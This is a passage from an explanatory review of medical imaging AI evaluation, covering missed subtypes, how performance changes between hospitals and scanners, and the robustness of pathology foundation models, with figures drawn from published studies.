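Small numbers can also make a system look safer than the evidence shows. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) examined Transpara's results at Johns Hopkins for women with previous breast surgery or a metal or gel marker left from a biopsy. Earlier tests had mostly excluded these women, who accounted for a fifth of the mammograms in this study. The researchers describe the sensitivity as "preserved", at about 90% in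 both groups compared with 92% in other women. The 90% figures are based on only 21 and 20 cancers, and their confidence intervals extend down to about 70%.

At the stricter threshold, the false alarm rate was about 6% in both groups and 2.7% in other women. Each group contained more than 2,400 women without cancer, so there is little doubt that the rate was higher in these groups. A study of ordinary size can usually measure false alarms in an unusual group of patients, but measuring misses usually takes a much larger study.

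### Ways to find weak subtypes

An expert can search by listing the important subtypes and labelling the test cases before seeing any results, or by looking through the errors afterwards. The Adelaide study did both. Researchers have also tried to automate the search with software that sorts the images into groups.

Labelling cases by subtype in advance gives the clearest answer for any subtype on the list. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, did this with 13,390 small patches cut from mammograms. Their model had to tell normal patches from ones a radiologist had marked as suspicious. Its AUC was 0.975 and it found 92.7% of the suspicious patches, but only 81.0% of those with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape.

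With this many labelled cases, Woo and colleagues could also separate the effects of breast density, age and race, which overlap because density falls with age and varies by race. When they included all three in a regression, false alarms were linked to dense breasts, and age and race had no significant effect. But only 19 of the 579 patches with distortion were cancer, so the study provides little evidence about missed cancers of this kind.

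The results for one model don't carry over to another, either, so each system needs its own search for the cases it fails on. In the German study, Transpara did better than the average radiologist on cancers that appeared as distortion. It found 33 of 36, while the average radiologist found 24.

The main limit of labelling in advance is that it covers only what the expert thinks of. Chest drains and abnormal bone were both found by reviewing errors, which also takes less work because nobody has to label every case first. But a review works only if there are enough errors to show a pattern and someone recognises it. If a test set contains two cases of a rare disease and the model misses both, a reviewer may see two unrelated mistakes.

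Clustering software can look for error-prone groups of images without a list of known subtypes. A neural network converts each image into a long series of numbers before it gives an answer, and similar images tend to get similar numbers. The software groups images by these numbers and picks out the groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the images of collapsed lungs. It produced one group with few errors, in which 84% of the patients had drains, and one with many errors, in which 17% did. On the limb X-rays, it failed to separate the subtypes they already knew about.

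Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a more elaborate method to a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model was about 90% accurate in most of the groups, but the method consistently found some in which the model was less than 60% accurate. Dividing the patients by recorded details such as age, sex and other illnesses revealed no group that weak. This is good evidence that the usual breakdown by patient characteristics can miss large failures.

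Their most dramatic result is less convincing. In a collection of skin lesion images, they found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers on which the model was only 5% accurate. To score that low, the model must have called nearly all the harmless lesions cancer. The method sorts images partly by the model's answers, so it may simply have gathered the lesions that the model called malignant, and when cancer is this rare, most of those will be false alarms. Very low accuracy in a group therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system misses disease there.

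Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real data, so it is hard to check whether such software finds them. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, got around this by planting failures. In one experiment, they trained models to detect enlarged hearts but gave them very few side-view examples. They took the ten images most typical of the worst group the software found and counted how many belonged to the planted weak subtype. On average, 62% to 91% did, depending on whether the software used the images, the written reports, the technical records or some combination. Only 30% of all the model's errors belonged to that subtype.

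The software did less well on a planted shortcut (54% to 64%, against 47% among all errors). When the planted fault was wrong labels, only three of the seven versions beat the simple count of errors. The best result, 91%, came from technical records that already stated the direction of the view, so an ordinary breakdown by view would have found the problem too. The weak subtype also made up 20% of every test set, far more than the share of abnormal bones in Adelaide.

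Other methods from 2026 try to make the groups easier to understand, or to find failures that earlier software overlooks:

- Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, work with models that first predict features a person can name, such as asymmetry, and then base the diagnosis on them. They group errors by the features that the model got wrong, so each group comes with a likely reason. Most medical systems are not built this way.
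- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, use a small labelled set to estimate missing details, such as a patient's age band or the image quality, from the image itself.
- Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, sort X-rays by their balance of fine and coarse detail. They argue that networks learn to ignore differences in how an image was taken, so clustering on a network's own numbers can hide failures that those differences cause.

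All three give less weight to very small groups, leave them out or merge them. Halimi and colleagues, for example, combine every group of fewer than ten images into one. This is statistically sound because error rates in tiny groups are mostly noise. But a group like the six abnormal hips could easily go unnoticed, so clustering is better at finding common weaknesses than rare ones.

People also have to work out what the cases in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people use these tools, found that different users drew different conclusions from the same group. It also found that a description can fit most images in a group even when the model doesn't do badly across all images that fit it. For example, a group of errors in which most patients are elderly doesn't establish that the model fails on elderly patients. Checking this requires testing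 the model on new cases that fit the description, and for a rare subtype that may again mean finding several hundred.

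## Does the advantage survive a move to another hospital?

An AI that outperforms experts in a study may do worse than them at another hospital because the patients and images there are different, a problem called distribution shift. Researchers look for its effects through external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. Few studies also test experts on that data, which is necessary to find out whether the AI still outperforms them.

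### What changes between hospitals

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of software that outlines brain tumours. A research team trains it on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans, mostly of older patients. A hospital then runs it on ordinary 1.5-tesla scans of patients with a different range of ages. The image quality, brain sizes and types of tumour all differ from those in the training scans.

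For a comparison with experts, the differences that matter most are in the mix of patients, the prevalence, the equipment and protocols, and the shortcuts available. A hospital can calculate an AUC from its own labelled cases, but that will reveal only some of them:

| What differs | Example | Does the AUC change? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | More of the fractures are subtle | Yes, if the AI is worse at some subtypes than others |
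| Prevalence | 2% of patients have the disease instead of 20% | No |
| Equipment and protocols | A new scanner or a lower X-ray dose | Only if it changes how the AI ranks diseased and healthy cases |
| Shortcuts | Fewer of the collapsed lungs have a chest drain | Yes, unless the shortcut works just as well there |

Prevalence doesn't affect AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Adding more healthy cases of the same kind doesn't change that chance. Sensitivity and specificity also stay the same. Accuracy and F1 do change, and according to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), they are among the most common scores in comparisons of medical imaging algorithms.

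A change of equipment can leave the AUC unchanged and still make the software much less useful. If a new scanner halves every score in the first section's five-scan example, the order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.83. But at an operating point of 0.35, the software now finds only one of the two diseased cases, because the other's score has dropped from 0.4 to 0.2.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) found this with a breast cancer model in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They set the model's operating point on images from one make of scanner and then ran it on three others. The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. On one make, sensitivity plus specificity minus one (a common summary that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test) was only 0.295. It rose to 0.651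 after the team adjusted the scores from that make to match the distribution of scores from the original scanner. The Adelaide hip-fracture model's AUC also held up at Stanford, but its sensitivity fell by 20 points.

This correction needs only a few hundred unlabelled cases, but it assumes that disease is about as common at the new hospital as at the old one. If disease is more common there, the scores should be higher, and the correction would wrongly lower them. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the wrong remedy can do serious harm, so a hospital needs to know what kind of shift it has. Watching the software's scores isn't enough to detect a shift reliably. With 250 mammography examinations, a check of the scores detected only 25% of simulated scanner changes, while most checks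 of the images detected at least 80%.

Equipment varies even within one national programme. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, which is most of the machines in the UK's breast screening programme, and found a range of software versions, processing settings and radiation doses. It did not measure how much these differences affect AI.

### The effect of mix alone

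In the first section's hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, one in ten diseased cases had the dangerous form. The experts found 90% of each form, while the AI found 95% of the mild cases and 60% of the dangerous ones. Suppose a second hospital, perhaps one that takes referrals, also has 1,000 diseased cases in 10,000 scans, but half are dangerous. The AI finds 475 of the 500 mild cases and 300 of the 500 dangerous ones.

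| | 900 mild, 100 dangerous | 500 mild, 500 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| AI's sensitivity | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Experts' accuracy | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| AI's accuracy | 95.55% | 94.15% |

The AI and the experts each perform as well on every subtype as they did before, and the prevalence is the same. But the AI now misses 225 diseased patients, while the experts miss 100.

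The AI still has the higher accuracy because it raises fewer false alarms among the 9,000 healthy patients. Its sensitivity drops below the experts' once the dangerous form makes up more than one in seven of the diseased cases, but its accuracy stays higher until that share reaches about two thirds. The second hospital could therefore repeat the study, confirm that the AI is more accurate, and not notice that it misses more than twice as many patients as the experts do. The change would be easier to see in AUC. For the first section's system, which has an AUC of 0.98 on the mild form and 0.70 on the dangerous one, the overall AUC would fall from 0.952 to 0.84.

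If the study reported results for each subtype, a hospital that knows its own mix of subtypes can do this calculation before buying anything. The calculation can't account for different equipment or the absence of shortcuts the AI relied on, because these change the error rates.

### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, carried out one of the first tests of this kind in radiology. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose images CheXNet's developers had used, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both. These were the AUCs for pneumonia on images that the models had not seen in training:

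| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai model's AUC fell by 0.085 when it was tested at NIH. Part of that drop may have come from harder cases or poorer labels at NIH, because even the model trained there scored only 0.750. Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

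The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 when Zech and colleagues tested it on images from both together, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. This drop overstates the loss, because the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals inflated the 0.931. At each hospital separately, the model was about as good as the one trained there alone. Mount Sinai's labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays and NIH's in 1.2%. At those rates, if someone draws one diseased and one healthy X-ray from the combined set, the diseased one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH about 73% of the time. A program that gives every Mount Sinai image the higher score gets all those pairs right without examining the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that such a program would have an AUC of 0.861.

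A neural network can easily identify where an image came from. One that the team trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished images taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without a single error. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use signs of the scanner as a shortcut to predict pneumonia even within one hospital.

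To test whether the models exploited such differences, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same prevalence, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the model scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This is the study's strongest evidence because the researchers changed only the prevalence at each hospital, while the main comparison involved several differences at once. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

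No radiologists read the images, so the study says nothing about whether an AI would have kept a lead over them.

### Hip fractures after matching

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and other members of the same group examined how much of a model's performance came from the disease and how much from the patient and hospital details associated with it. They used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. With the same method, they also predicted from the image which scanner had taken it (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the request as urgent (0.79). Hospital details of this kind predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, better than the X-rays did.

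The team then matched each of the 207 fracture images in the test set to a similar image without a fracture. Matching should make little difference if a model detects the fracture itself, but it removes the model's advantage if the model relies on signs that the patient is old or came through the emergency department.

| How the team chose the images without a fracture | Model's AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
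| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, urgency and other hospital details | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 is no better than guessing, so the model had apparently learned very little about fractures. Matching by age and sex, the usual precaution, would not have revealed this.

The result probably isn't typical of good models. The researchers wanted to compare many models quickly, so they shrank the images to 299 pixels across and retrained only the last step of a network built for everyday photographs. They had only 572 fracture images for training. When they repeated the test on the Adelaide model, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model had more fractures to learn from and used a detailed image cropped to the hip, which removes markers at the edges. The test was less strict because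 the Adelaide data had fewer details to match on, but it still shows that a fall from 0.78 to 0.52 isn't inevitable.

This reliance on context is also a problem when the AI assists a radiologist, even at the hospital where it was trained. The radiologist already knows that the patient is 85 and has fallen. If the AI's score is high partly for those same reasons, the radiologist will count them twice.

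### How far performance usually falls

The largest reviews of external validation in radiology cover papers from 2015 to early 2021. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared the performance of 86 algorithms on internal and external data. They found that 81% did worse on external data, 49% lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 24% lost at least 0.10. None of the study features they examined explained which algorithms lost the most.

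Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, were able to make the comparison in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 60 of the 77 studies (78%), the loss was 10% or less. The remaining 22% is close to the 24% for which Yu and colleagues found large losses, so the two reviews broadly agree. Both raise the possibility of publication bias. Researchers whose model fails elsewhere may never publish the result, so the true average loss could be larger.

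*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a later review of six studies, reports that AUC typically fell by only about 0.03 but that specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points. The 24-point drop comes from one study, which tested software for detecting broken necks on 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without. The software's specificity was 94% on the original data and 70% on older trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed. In the three other studies that reported specificity, the change ranged from a one-point loss to a four-point gain. A large loss of specificity is possible, but six studies are too few to show how common it is.

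Even a typical loss can matter, because the AI's lead over experts is often small. In the studies described earlier, CheXNeXt led radiologists on pneumonia by 0.028 in AUC, and the Adelaide model led on hip fractures by 0.025. A fall of 0.03 would eliminate either lead if the radiologists did as well at the new hospital as at the old one.

Tests of newer systems often report only the AI's results. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) gives AUCs between 0.81 and 0.96 for different findings on 1,092 outside X-rays in Brazil, but no scores for radiologists. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) tested Qwen3, a general-purpose language model, on finding errors in 44,839 written reports from a second centre. Its accuracy rounded to 100%, but its balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, was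 94%. The paper reports no human scores for that centre, so the results don't show whether the model would beat a human checker there.

### Experts on the same outside data

Suppose an AI has an AUC of 0.93 at its home hospital and 0.87 at another, and experts score 0.90 at the first. If the experts also score 0.90 at the second, the AI has gone from 0.03 ahead to 0.03 behind. But if the second hospital's cases are harder and the experts score 0.82 there, the AI's lead has grown to 0.05. We therefore can't tell from the AI's scores alone whether it has kept its lead.

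Most studies don't show whether an AI's advantage over experts survives a move to another hospital. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 studies of brain and spine imaging published in 2025. Of these, 76% included external validation, but only 19% compared the AI with experts, and that share was also low among the externally validated studies. The 76% is probably too high for the whole field, because the reviewers searched for papers that mentioned terms such as "external validation" or "bias". *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found external validation in only 40 of 213 studies, and most of those used another public data set instead of a hospital's own patients. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (2026)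 found external validation in 11 of 40 studies.

Shelmerdine and colleagues tested 26 radiologists and the AI on the same outside X-rays. But they measured the gap between the AI and the radiologists on only one collection of images, so their study can't show whether it had widened or narrowed.

Two mammography studies from 2026 come closer. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the commercial program ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that had three makes of machine. They used one operating point throughout and compared the AI with the programme's usual reading by two radiologists, who discussed any suspicious case with colleagues.

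| Machine | Cancers | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI's sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity | AI's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 83.8% | 90.5% | 97.6% | 76.9% |
| Philips | 35 | 94.3% | 65.7% | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| GE | 21 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 97.6% | 77.6% |

The AI found more cancers than the radiologists on Siemens machines, but it also raised many more false alarms. On Philips machines, it found far fewer cancers. An executive at the manufacturer said most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference.

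The AI gave images from Philips machines much lower scores, so much of the problem there was probably the operating point. When Blum and colleagues chose a separate operating point for each make, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips and 87.7% on Siemens, but the AI still found only 77.1% of the cancers on Philips machines. With 35 cancers, these figures are rough, and the researchers tested the operating points on the same data they used to choose them. The comparison also favours the radiologists, because a cancer that the AI alone flagged counted only if doctors diagnosed it within a year.

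Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied Google's mammography AI first on old records and then in live use in Britain's National Health Service. On the records of 115,973 women, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. Both figures are low because the study counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI's specificity was slightly lower than the first reader's, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

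The team then ran the AI silently at 12 screening sites, where its results did not affect anyone's care. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old records under a comparable definition of cancer. But in the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the operating points mainly on images from about 2016, and the live test began in late 2023. By then the services had newer scanners, and the human readers were raising fewer false alarms, which a test of the AI alone would not have shown.

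New operating points reduced the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the first readers at both services. The live test included only 73 cancers, too few to show whether the AI still found more of them than the readers did.

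## Why do pathology models depend on the laboratory and the scanner?

A pathology image takes more steps to produce than an X-ray, which is taken directly from the patient. A laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, slices it, dyes it and uses a scanner to photograph it under magnification. Each step changes how the tissue looks, and no two laboratories do all of them in the same way. When a pathology model does worse at a new hospital, the scanner may therefore be only part of the problem. Researchers can isolate the scanner's effect fairly well by running the same glass slide through several scanners.

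### From tissue sample to image

Technicians first soak the tissue in a fixative, usually formalin, to stop it from decaying. They embed it in wax and cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Most slices then get two dyes, haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Finally, a scanner photographs the slide piece by piece and joins the pieces into one very large image. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, list the variations that can enter along the way. The main ones are:

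| Step | What differs | What changes in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing | Time in the fixative, handling | Shrinkage, and how strongly the tissue takes up dye |
| Cutting | Thickness of the slice, state of the blade | Depth of colour, folds and tears |
| Staining | Strength and age of the dyes, time in them | Paler or darker tissue, more blue or more pink |
| Scanning | Light source, lens, focus, the maker's software | Contrast, sharpness, colour and fine detail |

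Preparation can also leave a stray piece of another patient's tissue, called a floater, on the slide. A pathologist who sees a scrap of bowel among prostate samples will suspect it doesn't belong there and can ask for more slices from the same block to check. Software that judges a slide by its most suspicious area has no such check unless its developers add one, so a scrap of someone else's tumour could make a healthy patient's slide look positive. Homeyer and colleagues advise developers to keep such flaws in their test sets when the software will be used on slides that have them.

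### How a model comes to encode the hospital

Most recent pathology software starts from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on slides from many organs without diagnosis labels. The model converts each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, often 1,000 or more. Developers then train a much smaller program to turn those numbers into an answer, such as "tumour" or "normal". Many products can use the same foundation model, and they may then share its weaknesses.

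Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that training a network on images without diagnoses encourages it to learn whatever patterns recur in them. These include patterns produced by disease, but also those produced by a laboratory's dyes and scanner.

The numbers can reveal the hospital without doing harm if the hospital is unrelated to the diagnosis. But if one hospital supplies most of the malignant patches and another most of the benign ones, a program can use the hospital as a shortcut, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models did. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a pathology model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

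### Measuring the hospital's influence

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they picked out the 50 others to which the model had given the most similar numbers. They counted how many of these neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre, added up both counts over all the patches, and divided one by the other:

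robustness index = neighbours of the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

If the average patch has 30 neighbours of the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre (some will be both), the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, scoring 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow each scored 0.93. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the older Phikon's 0.84.

An index of 1 is easy to reach. Two randomly chosen patches in this collection are as likely to share a cancer type as a centre (21% in both cases), so a program that gave each patch random numbers would also score about 1. The index compares the strength of the two signals but doesn't measure how well a model captures either.

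De Jong and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the centre from each model's numbers, and it was right for 93% to 99% of patches. Even with Virchow2's numbers, it identified the centre 96% of the time and the cancer type only 79% of the time. Part of that difference may come from patches with too little information to identify the cancer type.

When a nearest-neighbour classifier got the cancer type wrong, the patches that caused the error came from the same centre as the misclassified patch more often than the one in five expected by chance. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these patches came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. The centre was therefore contributing to wrong answers, at least in this simple kind of classifier.

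Kömen, de Jong and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with a larger benchmark, PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, where several of them work, it contains about 100,000 image patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 classes of tissue and disease. The team tested 20 foundation models and could use the numbers the models produced to identify a patch's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

PathoROB has a different robustness index, which ignores neighbours that match a patch in both class and hospital, or in neither. If S is the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and H is the number with a different class from the same hospital, then

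PathoROB index = S ÷ (S + H)

This index runs from 0 to 1, so its values can't be compared with the earlier ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for the 20 models, none of which was fully robust.

Grisi and colleagues object that this index can rest on a small and changing part of the data. On PathoROB's images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to a model's score, because the rest had no neighbours of either type that the index counts. The researchers devised a measure that covers every patch by checking whether patches of the same class from other hospitals are closer than patches of a different class from the same hospital. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the objection matters mainly for their exact scores. But every model had some patches for which the hospital had more influence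 than the disease, from 9% of patches for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

A poor score doesn't necessarily mean poor diagnoses. In the same data, Hibou-L's numbers still separated tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 97%. This is possible if a model's numbers divide the patches first by hospital and then by disease within each hospital. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) saw the first of these divisions when Phikon-v2 processed lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals. Images from the three hospitals with the same scanner formed a single group, while those from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate groups. In this case, the scanner seems to have affected the model's numbers more than the rest of the laboratory's work did.

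Such a model may work well at hospitals that supplied both tumour and normal tissue for training. It is more likely to fail if hospital and diagnosis were correlated in the training data, or if a new scanner produces image patches with features unlike those in the classifier's training data. Grisi and colleagues found that models with better scores on their measure lost less accuracy when the researchers introduced a shortcut, so the scores give some indication of how a model will behave.

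Individual slides can have signatures too. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on prostate cancer grading, where one grade's difference can decide whether a patient has treatment or only monitoring. They used nine slides from nine patients at one hospital. When the training and test patches came from the same slide, accuracy was 72% to 80%. When the classifier trained on eight slides and graded the ninth, accuracy fell to 47% to 60%. Virchow2, the most robust model in de Jong and colleagues' test, tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides.

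These drops probably overstate the effect of preparation, because cancers also differ between patients, neighbouring patches on a slide often show parts of the same growth, and eight patients are very few to learn from. But the score will clearly be too high if patches from the same slide appear in both the training and test data.

### The same slides on different scanners

Hospitals differ in their patients, staining and scanners, so comparing a model's results between hospitals doesn't separate the effects of the three. Scanning the same slides on different scanners isolates the scanner's effect. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested pathology foundation models this way. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), they found that AUC remained largely stable, but calibration changed from one scanner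 to another. Calibration is how well a model's predicted probabilities match what actually happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patches that it gives an 80% chance of being cancer are cancer.

Roschewitz and colleagues found the same pattern with mammography machines. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) points out that in pathology, too, it changes a model's sensitivity at a fixed operating point.

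In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' scores vary between scanners. They scanned 323 lung cancer samples on six scanners and used five foundation models to predict from the images whether each tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which helps determine which drugs a patient gets. For each test sample, they divided the standard deviation of the scores across scanners by the mean score. This ratio averaged between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the model.

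It is hard to tell from that large figure how many patients would be affected. The scores were on a scale where zero means a 50% probability, so a sample near 50% has an average score near zero, and dividing by that average can turn a small change into a huge ratio. The figure also doesn't show how many samples crossed the operating point and got a different answer.

An older study gives a better idea of how much of the loss at a new hospital comes from the scanner. Swiderska-Chadaj, de Bel and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance*, trained a network to find prostate cancer on 582 slides from several centres. Its AUC was 0.98 in cross-validation on those slides. They then tested it on two independent sets, first as originally scanned and then after rescanning the slides on the scanner used for the training data. They also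 tried adjusting the original images by computer:

| Images | AUC, first set (85 slides) | AUC, second set (50 slides) |
|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Rescanned on the training scanner | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Original scans, colours adjusted | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Original scans, colours and style adjusted | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Rescanning recovered about a third of the lost AUC on the second set. It recovered none on the first, although the network's best accuracy there rose from 83% to 87%. The sets had only 50 and 85 slides, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be noise. Still, the scanner evidently didn't explain the whole loss, and staining, preparation and the mix of patients could also have contributed.

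The last row suggests that most of the loss in AUC came from how the slides looked rather than from the patients. Adjusting the images brought both AUCs back almost to the original level without changing whose tissue they showed.

### What the remedies fix

The adjustment that worked so well is a form of stain normalisation, in which software changes new images to resemble those in the training data. The simpler version changes only the colours, and it helped on one set of slides but not on the other. The better version used a second neural network to redraw each image, which also changed its sharpness. Such a network could in principle add or remove details that matter to the diagnosis. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, therefore advises laboratories to keep the original slide as the reference.

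The result may also not hold for foundation models. Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the models' numbers, but according to Ebbert and Della Corte, this did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

A second remedy is to retrain the foundation model itself on matched scans, which show the same tissue under different conditions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* used a public collection with 46 types of human tissue, 13 versions of the standard stain and seven scanners. In training, the model is given a patch and has to pick out the same spot in an image made with a different scanner or stain. The wrong choices all come from that same image, so the model can't use the look of the scanner or stain to find the match and has to rely on the tissue.

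Filiot and colleagues also retrained foundation models, ten of them, and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. They had not published their method by September 2026, so other researchers can't reproduce it. Both teams worked on these five models:

| Model | PathoROB index before | After Filiot and colleagues' retraining | After training on matched scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
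| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

These gains in robustness are large, but those on other tasks were much smaller. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% increase in overall performance, which is the average improvement in the models' combined rankings on three benchmarks. The underlying scores changed far less. On one benchmark, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. On another, which covers tasks such as grading tumours and predicting survival, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

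Training on matched scans also made calibration worse in four of the seven models in that study, which is worrying because calibration is what changed between scanners in Thiringer and colleagues' test. On one large cancer classification task, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The models may have lost either a shortcut that had inflated their earlier scores or real information about disease, and the experiments can't show which. The researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so the gains on that benchmark are probably somewhat overstated. They caution that none of their results measures diagnostic accuracy.

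Carloni and colleagues trained only a small network between the foundation model and the EGFR prediction. Variation between scanners fell by 69% with Phikon but by only 8% with Prov-GigaPath, and AUC rose slightly with all five foundation models. Training on more scanners helped, up to about five, as long as the scanners were different enough. Two scanners from the same manufacturer added little.

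More varied training data should help for the same reason, and Kömen and colleagues found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). Thiringer and colleagues, however, found that neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness to a change of scanner. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models with older networks under eleven kinds of simulated image change. The foundation models were more robust, but medium-sized ones did as well as the largest or better.

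*Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its model is the most robust of those compared. Aignostics, which developed the model, also helped create the robustness benchmark PathoROB, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### From benchmarks to diagnoses

Most of this evidence is about the numbers inside a model or artificial tasks. De Jong and colleagues' classifier, for example, had to identify which of five organs a patch came from, which a pathologist nearly always knows already. This is a reasonable test of whether the hospital influences a model, but it doesn't measure how often cancers are missed.

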